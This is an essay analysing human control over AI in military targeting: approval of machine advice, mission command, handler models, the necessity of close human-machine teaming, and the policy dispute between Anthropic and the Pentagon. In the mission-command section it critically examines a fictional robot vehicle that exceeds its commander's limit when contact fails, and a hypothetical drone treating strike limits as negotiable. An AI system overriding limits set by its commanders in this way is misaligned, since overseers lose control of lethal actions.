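Scharre asked Sparrow whether machine-led warfare was something to pursue or avoid, and the 2023 article gives reasons for both. Software that tracks every unit could prevent friendly-fire deaths. Commanders owe their troops protection from needless risk, and faster targeting gives the enemy less time to shoot. A country fighting a just war also has a strong moral reason to field the force most likely to win. The strength of these reasons depends on how well the software works, as Patriot missile batteries showed when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

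Others fear that an AI general would use soldiers as cannon fodder. Sparrow and Henschke separate this fear into two complaints. The first, that the machine would waste lives, is a doubt about its competence, and a record of victories with fewer casualties would answer it. The second is about respect, and would remain however few people died. Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means, and it is difficult to see how a program could show soldiers that kind of respect.

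A further objection comes from republican political thought, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if it is used kindly. Power stops being arbitrary when whoever holds it must answer to the reasons and interests of the people under it. A program can print a reason for sending a squad forward, but it has nothing at stake and, as Sparrow put it in the April interview, does not stand behind its words as a person does.

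Sparrow and Henschke answer both objections by arguing that human command raises the same worries. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist. Their officers hold something close to arbitrary power over them and must sometimes sacrifice soldiers' lives in ways that no soldier would describe as being treated as an end.

This reply is partly fair, but someone who enlisted to serve under officers has not obviously agreed to serve under a program. An officer's power also has limits, since soldiers may refuse an unlawful order and a court can try the officer who gave it. (Who should take the blame for a machine's order is a separate problem.) Sparrow and Henschke admit to a lingering sense that putting machines in command treats them as better than people. They add that anyone who shares this sense will find it hard to explain why a machine that may not send soldiers to their deaths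 may choose which enemies to kill.

Machine leadership could also have a practical drawback. In the later podcast, Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint in occupied territory why they are there and hearing that a computer sent them. Henschke thinks local people would distrust such a force even if it obeyed every law of war.

### Where the team ends

Sparrow and Henschke concede that whether a team is human-led or machine-led depends on where one draws its boundary. In the gun crew example, the program leads if the team is only the crew and the targeting program, because the program chooses what to hit and the crew loads the shells. But a person leads if the team also includes the brigade commander, who set the program to look for rocket launchers and can switch it off.

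Sparrow used taxis to make the point on the podcast with Scharre. A passenger who tells a robot taxi where to go seems to be in charge of a machine, while a driver who is routed by an algorithm at a company like Uber seems to be under a machine's control. Yet people run the company in both cases. An autonomous weapon has similar layers of control. Ground crews refuel and rearm it on its schedule, but above them, one hopes, a human commander has set its limits.

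The concession weakens any general claim about who leads, though the dispute still has substance. Almost every army is human-led if the boundary is wide enough to include the government at the top, even when a crew cannot question its next target. It is more informative to ask, for each decision, which person could have changed it and whether that person had the time and information to do so.

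## The view that approving machine advice is not control

Some critics of AI-assisted targeting think that an officer can approve every strike without controlling any of them. They argue that by the time the officer signs off, the software may already have determined what the officer knows, which options are open and how long there is to think.

Ingvild Bode (2026), who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that debates about control give too little recognition to human agency. Agency here is roughly a person's ability to form a judgement and act on it, so an officer can have full authority over a strike but very little agency. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025), which Bode wrote with colleagues, argues that armed forces must build agency in at every stage, from before development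 to the review after use. If so, an officer can lose control because of a design decision that engineers made years earlier.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) make the legal version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They point out that lawyers have studied autonomous weapons much more than decision-support systems, and they dispute the idea that such software is merely an aid. The International Committee of the Red Cross has for years urged governments to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that endanger life.

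The argument reached the US Congress on 16 September 2026, when witnesses at a hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Less than seven months earlier, American forces had bombed a school in Minab, Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) opens with that strike. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The commission also put a Red Cross submission into the record.

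### How an approval loses its content

In the brigade's hunt for rocket launchers, the ranking affected which of the forty vehicles anyone reviewed. Information the software omits matters even more. If it never passes on the picture of washing on a line behind the barn, the commander cannot weigh the danger to the family and sees no reason on the screen to refuse.

Some of these omissions are policy choices that nobody presents as such. An engineer who hides every vehicle with a score below 0.8 has chosen to let the brigade miss more launchers so that analysts get fewer false alarms. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political and ethical choices built into a system's design, where commanders do not see them.

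A first suggestion also pulls later judgements toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An analyst who reads "launcher, 91 percent" before opening the picture will look for launch tubes, and fence posts under a tarpaulin may start to resemble them. Similarly, a commander who receives three plans for destroying a truck will compare them and may never ask whether the truck is worth destroying.

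Lack of time makes both problems worse. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that anyone who approves a thousand targets in a day is "rubber-stamping". A thousand approvals in a ten-hour shift leave 36 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file. The group adds that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983, had a single alarm to consider, and that modern software might have given him dozens at once.

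Hidden reasons are a particular problem for the law. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose a program estimates that an attack on a truck will kill three civilians, and headquarters has set a limit of five. The officer may read the estimate as permission, although three deaths could well be excessive for one truck. The officer also can't tell whether the estimate included people asleep in a nearby barn. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on such models can displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists opacity, automation bias and statistical inference among the things that erode people's capacity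 to apply the law.

Finally, refusing usually takes more explaining than agreeing, because an officer who approves can point to the system. An officer who refuses may have to write a justification, and will look foolish if the truck later fires on the brigade. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *A* the trouble from approving a bad strike, and *R* the trouble from refusing a good one. An officer who cared only about avoiding trouble would refuse when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*. If refusing a good strike brings four times as much trouble as approving a bad one, this officer keeps approving until the chance of error passes 80 percent.

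Requiring the same paperwork for both answers would not be enough. Even with *A* and *R* equal, the threshold would fall only to 50 percent, which is far too high for a decision to kill. An army that wanted officers to refuse at a 10 percent chance of error would have to make a wrongful approval nine times as bad for the officer as a wrongful refusal. Officers also have consciences, so they will often do better than this, but the usual incentives push them toward approving when they should refuse.

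One objection is that human staffs also filter what a general sees, recommend a favourite option, work to deadlines and resent being overruled. I think the objection is right that commanders never had the unassisted judgement some critics seem to remember.

But a general can ask a staff officer why the barn is missing from the file, and the officer can go and look. Staffs in different headquarters also make different mistakes, whereas one program can make the same mistake in all of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture" and expect it to make deception and surprise harder to recognise.

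### Meaningful human control as a standard

Diplomats and campaigners have never agreed on exactly what meaningful human control requires beyond formal approval. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most versions share:

- Operators have enough training, and the system gives them clear and reliable enough information, to make informed decisions.
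- A person can step in to change the system's settings, switch it off or stop an attack, with enough time to understand what is happening.
- Engineers have designed and tested the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- Someone is accountable at each stage of the system's life, from design to retirement.

The standard developed around weapons that might act alone, so the hard part was ensuring that a person could step in. A program that only recommends meets that requirement automatically, because nothing happens until someone agrees. For such a program, most of the difficulty lies in the first element, which is also the easiest to satisfy on paper, with a training certificate and a well-organized display. To be meaningful for decision support, the standard has to cover what the officer knew and how much time the officer had to decide.

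Official wording has become looser. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the UN group's final report a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. In November, governments agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Those talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a binding treaty might not cover machine advice such as a ranked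 list of targets.

### Judgement in the order

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows down autonomous machines, which armies want for their speed. They would instead have humans exercise judgement when giving the order. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and a subordinate works out how to do it.

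Devitt made an earlier, stricter proposal with the same name in 2023. Devitt's "advance control directives" set out well-bounded actions that a system may take in a range of scenarios, much as patients record the treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine more discretion, because it also has to interpret what the commander intended.

In their version, engineers and soldiers train, test and certify the machine months before the operation. Just before the mission, the commander sets its purpose, the acceptable risk and when the machine must report back. The machine then decides how to carry out the mission.

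Their worked example is a fictional rescue. A soldier is bleeding, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander uses a robot vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast but exposed one, a partly covered track through trees, and a slow, steep, well-hidden path. The commander chooses the track and prioritises concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

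Dust on the track forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, so it informs the commander and carries on. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7 percent. It sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about this partway through and approves.

If the planned trip took 40 minutes, the limit was two minutes and the detour added 2 minutes 48 seconds. Hardly anyone would leave a soldier to die over 48 seconds. But the order did not cover what to do if the commander was out of reach, and the vehicle responded by relaxing the commander's limit. The later approval meant little, because the vehicle would already have been on the detour when a refusal arrived. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, but it is also a clear example of an order given in advance being applied to a situation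 that nobody foresaw.

The same reasoning would be alarming in an attack. The brigade's commander approved a strike on the launcher only if no other vehicle was within 200 metres. If the drone lost contact, a second truck pulled up and the launcher was about to escape, a program that treats limits as negotiable could infer that the commander mainly wanted the launcher destroyed. Hepworth and colleagues call the rescue vehicle's choice a "failsafe-mode action", but Scharre's fail-safe rule is nearly the opposite, since it limits a drone that has lost contact to what a person has already approved.

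Commanders could avoid some of this by marking which limits are flexible and adding a rule for lost contact. In the rescue story, the vehicle repeats the mission back before it leaves, which would be a good time to ask what it will do if nobody answers. But no list of rules will cover everything. A patient who refuses a ventilator may have been imagining years on one, not three days after an operation. The order is also least likely to cover unfamiliar conditions, where trained software, as ARI notes, is not reliably predictable.

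Advance orders give the commander time to think before the rush, and the 200-metre condition is a good use of that time. They don't remove the other problems. The rescue commander chose among three routes that the software had proposed, using the software's own risk estimates. Hepworth and colleagues first answer "yes and no" to whether four principles of mission command apply to machines. They use their story to change that answer to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative. The evidence is also thin, because an invented mission can explain the idea but cannot show that a real vehicle would behave as well.

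### Judgement from long familiarity

In the handler model described in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, much of the human work happens even earlier, during training. Soldiers already rely on dogs whose minds they cannot inspect, because long experience with a particular dog lets them sense when it is about to misbehave. The paper argues that people should get to know opaque software in the same way. It cautions against relying heavily on programs' explanations of themselves, because these can be wrong or give the handler a false sense of security.

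The handler joins while the system is still in training, sees the data and the mistakes, and tries to trick or break it. In the field, an officer assigns the task, but the handler decides whether releasing the system would be lawful and safe, and can halt a strike. After the system carries out the task, the handler helps to find faults and has a say in retraining. The paper also makes the handler responsible for what the system does, which raises separate legal questions.

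Suppose a handler spends a winter with a drone program that recognises rocket launchers. It mistakes farm machinery for a launcher in 3 of 100 test runs at midday and in 22 of 100 at dusk, when the shadows are long, but displays about the same confidence in both. In spring an officer orders a strike at dusk, and the program displays 91 percent confidence that the target is a launcher. A newcomer might approve the strike, but the handler has seen the program make too many mistakes in this light and holds the drone back until another sensor has checked the target.

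This deals with hidden reasons better than a paragraph of machine-written explanation does. It also makes refusal easier, because holding the system back is a normal part of the handler's job. But the handler's sense of the program depends on feedback. A dog handler sees the dog's mistakes, while a drone handler may never learn what a strike behind enemy lines hit. The paper accepts that new environments will always be difficult and that only research on real teams can settle how much explanations help.

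Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. Suppose an update arrives every two weeks and takes 20 hours to learn. A handler on a 40-hour week would spend a quarter of their working time relearning the software, and 5,000 users of one program would need 100,000 hours per update. Handlers who skipped the relearning could be worse off than if they had never learned the system, because they would feel confident about a version that no longer exists. An army could freeze the software instead, but it would wait longer for fixes while the enemy changed its jamming and decoys.

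Dogs also fail one at a time, whereas networked software, as the paper concedes, can spread a single fault across many weapons. The paper also concedes that handlers may become too attached to their machines, and cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. It suggests pairing the handler with the program and treating the vehicle as replaceable, so that losing a vehicle does not end the partnership. That might protect the soldier, but it does not address a fault in the program. The handler model looks practical for a small crew with a stable and dangerous machine. It is much less suited to a targeting program shared by many headquarters, because a few specialists would have to know the software for everyone and the approving officer would have to rely on their judgment.

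### Whether approval can be made real

Defenders of human approval think the critics have described bad practice. Annett and Giordano, in *Losing the Loop*, hold that as long as software only analyses and recommends, people remain the decision-makers and their judgement is "active, visible, and attributable". They worry more as systems gain autonomy. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that proponents also claim such systems promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the law.

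Software can also show people things they would otherwise miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application with optional AI tools that search reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians at risk. In the brigade's case, such a tool might have found the family before anyone picked a weapon. The account comes from the company's own engineers and a demonstration, so it is little evidence of how well the tool works in a war.

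Several critics accept that human approval of machine advice can improve. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend binding international norms, as well as guidance and training to help people assess the software's output critically. Nadibaidze and Bode (2026), in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, offer best practices for policymakers, developers and users. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to record the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging the machine, and keep a way of working without it.

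Most of the mechanisms have a plausible remedy. An interface can show the picture before the score, so that the analyst forms a view first. It can include "do not strike" among the options and prompt the officer for a reason whichever option they pick. More staff would mostly solve the shortage of time. If each of a thousand targets a day needs 20 minutes of review, a headquarters needs about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. That is expensive but feasible for an army that can afford a thousand strikes a day. Adding people won't help when a missile is seconds away. Omissions are also harder to fix, because nobody can ask about a vehicle they don't know about.

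These remedies might fail in practice, since people can click through a form that asks for reasons as quickly as one that doesn't. A headquarters could test reviewers by adding known errors to the list, much as airports show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. The reviewers' approval is a real safeguard against that kind of mistake if they reject 19 of 20 planted errors, but mostly a formality if they reject two. Experiments such as the one at West Point have begun to measure how people respond to bad advice, though a cadet in a test risks less by rejecting it than an officer in a war.

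## Is close teaming forced by combat or chosen?

People who favour military AI often argue that modern combat leaves armies no choice but to pair officers with software. Critics reply that armies create much of the pressure themselves, through the pace they set and the number of staff they employ. Each side may be right about different tasks. The distinction matters because a government can rewrite a rule or hire more analysts, but it cannot control when an incoming missile arrives.

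### The necessity test

One way to test a claim that combat requires teaming is to ask whether people or the machine could do the task alone. If people could, the army can do without the software, though it may need more time or staff. If the machine could, the army can automate the task. Combat forces some combination of the two only when neither could succeed alone.

Even then, combining a person and a machine does not require close teaming. A person could pick a target in the morning and a machine could attack it in the afternoon, with no exchange between them. Close teaming is an operational necessity only if such a hand-off would also fail because one needs something from the other while the decision is still open.

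Whether combat forces close teaming depends heavily on how the task is described. A useful description leaves out the arrangement it is meant to justify. "Stop the missile before it hits the ship" is a fair description because the enemy sets the deadline. People alone would fail to "strike a thousand targets by midnight", but only because someone at headquarters chose the number. "Strike with human approval" has the opposite fault, since a machine alone fails at it by definition.

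Failure is also usually a matter of degree. If a crew without software stopped six missiles in ten and a crew with it stopped nine, someone would still have to decide what counts as failure. Stopping six in ten is a failure for a ship that one hit could sink, but it might not be for an airfield with spare runways.

### Speed and warning time

Missile defence is the best case for the claim that combat forces close teaming. If a radar first detects an object 10 km away, and the object flies straight towards the radar at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives in about 33 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it arrives in 10.

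The defenders have only part of that time to decide. Suppose the radar needs four seconds to confirm that the object is real, they must hit it at least 2 km away, and their interceptor takes three seconds to fly that far.

| | 300 m/s | 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the object is 2 km away | 26.7 s | 8 s |
| Radar confirmation | −4 s | −4 s |
| Interceptor flight | −3 s | −3 s |
| Left for a decision | 19.7 s | 1 s |

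The faster object is a little over three times as fast but leaves the operator about a twentieth of the time. An operator can do something useful in 19.7 seconds, such as checking whether a friendly aircraft is nearby, but can at most press a button in one second.

Several slow objects arriving together can leave one operator short of time, just as a fast object can. If each check takes five seconds, the operator can check three of them but will run out of time during the fourth.

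ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. In the example above, a five-second rule would make it impossible to stop the faster object. The proposal avoids this by exempting time-critical defences and letting commanders seek waivers.

People alone therefore fail against fast or numerous missiles. A machine alone can usually shoot them down, and its most worrying mistake is to fire at a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. A person with one second to act is unlikely to prevent that, but could do so an hour earlier by marking the routes that friendly aircraft will use and deciding when to switch on the automatic mode. A person could also stop the system after a first bad shot. Such short warning times are a reason for automation within limits that people set, but they are too short for close teaming during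 the engagement.

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons already makes this allowance. It normally requires senior officials to review these weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets.

But warning time also depends on the defenders. If they had a radar aircraft that detected the faster object at 100 km, the same calculation gives them 91 seconds for a decision. A force without such an aircraft does need the automatic mode, but partly because of what its government decided to buy.

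### Data volume and scarce staff

Drones and satellites produce far more pictures than a headquarters can look through. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes what software can do with them. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history.

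The comparison is between the Scarlet Dragon exercises and a war. In the exercises, units started with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets, which do not hide among civilians or shoot back. Probasco's account relies heavily on interviews with people who built or used the system, and it leaves out operational details because the military still uses the system. It is therefore hard to know how similar the exercise workload was to the wartime one.

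It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. Maven highlights images for analysts, but it also gives army units direct access to satellite data and passes each request from the analyst to the commander to the firing unit. Soldiers without Maven do much of this by hand. A shared database with no AI would have saved some of those 2,000 people a lot of work.

By the necessity test, the 2003 cell is evidence that a large enough staff can do the job without the machine. A small staff would fail without it. The 18th Airborne Corps has a good reason to keep its staff small, because it has to deploy at short notice. It sent forces to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A headquarters of 2,000 people is slow to move and easy for an enemy to find. The army could leave most of the analysts at home and send them the pictures by satellite, but the cell would then depend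 on a link that an enemy might cut.

The machine would also be less effective without people, mainly because pictures are ambiguous. In the brigade's search for rocket launchers, the ranking improved only after an analyst labelled the grain trucks. Soldiers in the exercises also noticed that a detection program did worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Without them, the problem might have gone unnoticed, but this is better evidence that software needs regular maintenance than that it needs a person involved in each decision.

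So data volume comes closer than missile defence to forcing close teaming, at least for a small staff with moving targets. But if the workload grows to match what the software can produce, the human part shrinks again. Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 had to do this alone, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, from first look to approval. A 20-minute review of each target would take 333 people working at the same time.

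### Jamming in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the radio links to each other's small drones, often with jammers mounted on the vehicles that the drones attack. The link is then most likely to fail just before impact. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer on the target is 100 times stronger when the drone is 200 metres away than when it is 2 km away. The pilot's signal, from perhaps 8 km away, hardly changes over that stretch, and hills or buildings may block it completely as the drone descends. At 20 metres per second, the drone takes ten seconds to cover the last 200 metres.

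Developers on both sides have responded with software that takes over for the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link is lost.

Without this software, a pilot would often lose the drone to jamming at the last moment. Replacing the pilot entirely would be riskier, because the machine would have to find a target by itself among wrecks, decoys and friendly vehicles. So both halves of the test are met, at least until software gets better at telling targets from these other objects. But the pilot and the software only need a hand-off, in which the pilot chooses the target and the software completes the attack. During those ten seconds, neither can affect what the other does. Jamming forces armies to automate the end of the attack, and any close teaming has to happen before it.

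Under the US directive, such a drone would still count as semi-autonomous, like a missile that guides itself after launch. That seems reasonable for a tank in a field, which will still be a military target ten seconds later, but less so if a bus pulls up beside the tank, because nobody can call the drone off.

Drones can withstand jamming without even this much automation. Some trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and is unaffected by radio jamming, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag, so it does not suit every mission, but where it works, the pilot does not need the software.

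Longer missions under jamming are harder, because a drone that loses contact an hour before it reaches its target may find that the target has moved. Scharre would have it attack only what a person had already approved, so it would sometimes return without attacking. Whether that counts as failure depends on how badly the army needs the target destroyed that day. If reports about Russia's V2U are right, its designers accepted a risk of hitting the wrong target to reduce the risk of wasting a drone.

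### Rules and legal caution

Armies want software in these decisions because of the demands of combat. Those demands are much less of a reason for keeping people involved, which armies do partly because of rules.

The 2023 text of the American directive makes it easier for a developer to keep a person in the loop. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from both reviews if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A developer can therefore save a good deal of time by having an operator select the targets, even if the weapon would work just as well without one. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress must now be notified of any waiver, according to the Congressional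 Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A waiver would remove this time-saving reason for having an operator, but a weapon that could not function without one would still need one.

In a June 2026 memorandum, the president set an early September deadline for the new version and ordered yearly reviews after that. The new requirements, whatever they are, can't change a missile's flight time.

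Allies that face similar threats have also chosen different words for the human role. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British doctrine also uses the phrase "meaningful human control". If combat dictated the human role, the rules would probably be more precise and more alike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the American directive for repeating the 2012 wording without clearing up its ambiguity.

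But these rules are also connected to combat. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. A weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft has failed at its task, so a rule that prevents this is partly a response to combat. The law of war also matters in practice, because an army that kills many civilians can lose the allies and bases it needs.

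Congress may also extend the rules to AI that gives advice. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The guidelines would cover ranked target lists, which the weapons directive leaves out.

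### What operators accept and suppliers allow

Operators' views also affect how closely people and machines are teamed. Lushenko's survey found that officers trusted AI more when people kept some control over it, which gives designers a reason to include an approval step even if the software performs no better with one. A program office may see that step as necessary, because a system is useless if crews refuse to switch it on. But training and experience can change what crews accept, so a design that follows their current views may look overcautious a few years later.

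Suppliers shape the team through the products they build and the conditions they attach to their use. Anduril's drone can fly a whole mission alone, but the company keeps a person making the final decision. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic went further and made the human role a condition of use, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon.

Early that year, a Pentagon order called for suppliers to let the armed forces put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

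Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the first refusal on reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His claim concerns the second half of the necessity test, that the machine would fail without people. If Amodei is right, the limit reflects a technical fact as well as a company's preference. But the Pentagon objected largely to who would decide. It already had its own process for judging a weapon's reliability, and it did not want a supplier to make that judgement in advance through a contract.

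The dispute had little to do with a need that had arisen in battle. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Anthropic's model Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The company's ban on fully autonomous weapons also does not stop a model from ranking targets for an officer, or ensure that the officer has time to question the ranking. Supplier terms like these can put a person in the loop without producing close teaming.

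The government soon reduced the suppliers' influence. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Having that many suppliers makes one firm's refusal easier to work around. The June memorandum then barred suppliers from disabling models that the armed forces had deployed (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026), unless they had federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Under another provision, officials are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

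The rule against disabling models has a reasonable military purpose. A brigade that has replaced most of its analysts with a program cannot safely let the vendor withdraw it during a battle. But earlier staffing and purchasing decisions made the brigade this dependent. Close teaming can start as a design preference and become a practical necessity once an army has dismissed the people who knew how to work without the software.

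### How one army's choice becomes another's necessity

Leaders' belief that speed wins may be the most influential choice. Maven began with a few officials who held a version of this belief. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had the idea of using AI to analyse drone video. According to Lawfare, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, was impressed and formally approved the project in April 2017.

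Probasco concludes that the later system would not have existed without a handful of such people. This suggests that need alone was not enough, but it is only weak evidence against necessity, because the flood of drone video was real and somebody has to start any project. How leaders measured progress also mattered. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged it by how efficient targeting became. That left the developers free to change their plans, but a team judged on efficiency will naturally look for ways to go faster.

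Once one army goes faster, its enemy has to choose between being slower and making more mistakes. Suppose armies A and B can each review targets carefully or go fast. An army gains 3 points if it is faster than its enemy and loses 3 if it is slower. An army that goes fast also loses 2 points through mistakes, whatever the enemy does. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
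|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| **A goes fast** | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (+1 rather than 0) or fast (−2 rather than −3). The same is true for B, so both go fast and end up at −2, although both would have preferred to stay careful and get 0. Officers on each side can truthfully say that the enemy left them no choice. Sparrow and Henschke fear this situation, which they describe as an arms race that nobody particularly wants.

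This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Suppose being faster gained only 1 point, while being slower still lost 3. An army that went fast against a careful enemy would then get −1, worse than the 0 it gets by staying careful, so neither army would want to go fast first. Each would still go fast if it expected the other to. An agreement would have a much better chance, because each side would only need reassurance that the other will stay careful. Leaders who overestimate the value of speed could therefore start a race they would have avoided with a more accurate estimate.

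Another assumption in the table is that going faster means reviewing less. An army that got faster by hiring analysts or improving its radio links would avoid some of the mistakes that come from reviewing less, and its enemy would still have to respond.

International rules are the obvious way to reach the top left cell, but progress is slow. The agreement of 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons came after 13 years of discussion and gives experts two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasises the lack of a treaty mandate and blames American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

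Even a binding text would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see from outside how long an officer looked at a target before approving it. The same drone may also have a human-approved mode and an autonomous one, and changing a software setting is enough to switch between them. Without a way to verify compliance, an army that expects its enemy to cheat is in the situation shown in the right-hand column of the table, where going fast is the better reply.

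### When an army sets its own tempo

Critics of the necessity argument say that the attacker often sets the pace. A fixed target such as a bridge or a barracks will still be there next week, so a headquarters that decides to hit hundreds of them in one night has chosen its own deadline, even if people can't meet it without software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. On this view, even that figure does not by itself show that combat required such a pace.

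Defenders of a fast opening reasonably argue that missing the deadline has real consequences, even if the attacker set it. The attacker can surprise the enemy only once. After the first night, the enemy moves its launchers, hides its commanders and repairs its air defences, and every missile that survives may kill people the next day. A slower campaign could also last longer and do more harm overall.

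This reply is convincing for mobile targets but much less so for fixed ones. In an opening strike on 1,000 targets, 800 might be fixed and 200 mobile. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the fixed targets would take about 267 hours, which one analyst could complete in less than seven weeks before the war starts. Only the review of the mobile targets and a last check that nothing has changed at the fixed ones would have to wait until the night of the strike.

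The last check is essential, since a building can change its use without the file being updated. But comparing a recent picture with the file is a small, well-defined job, and software could help by flagging differences. If there are too few people to check every site that night, the army can postpone some of the strikes. Postponing a strike on a fixed target usually does little harm unless the target poses an immediate threat, as with an air-defence radar that could help shoot down the first wave of aircraft.

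The objection therefore holds against claims about the total number of strikes, but not against many claims about particular targets. A commander who says "we had to move at that speed" should be able to name the targets that would otherwise have escaped or fired.

### Which pressures call for close teaming

Time explains most of these results. Let *T* be the time before the chance to act is gone, *q* the time one useful exchange between person and machine takes, and *h* the time people would need to do the whole job alone. Close teaming can be operationally necessary only when *q* < *T* < *h*. If *T* is shorter than *q*, the machine has to act on instructions people gave earlier. If *T* is longer than *h*, people can do the job without the machine.

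The brigade's search for the launcher is a middle case, in which combat does require close teaming. Suppose the launcher will leave in an hour, analysts would need five hours to search all the video themselves, and correcting the software and getting a new ranking takes three minutes. The analysts have time for several corrections but not for an unaided search. The corrections are also necessary, because the software's first list was full of grain trucks.

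| Task | Time available | What the pressure calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a fast missile or a large salvo | Seconds | Full automation, within limits set beforehand |
| Finishing an attack after jamming cuts the link | Seconds | Automation of the final approach, or a cable |
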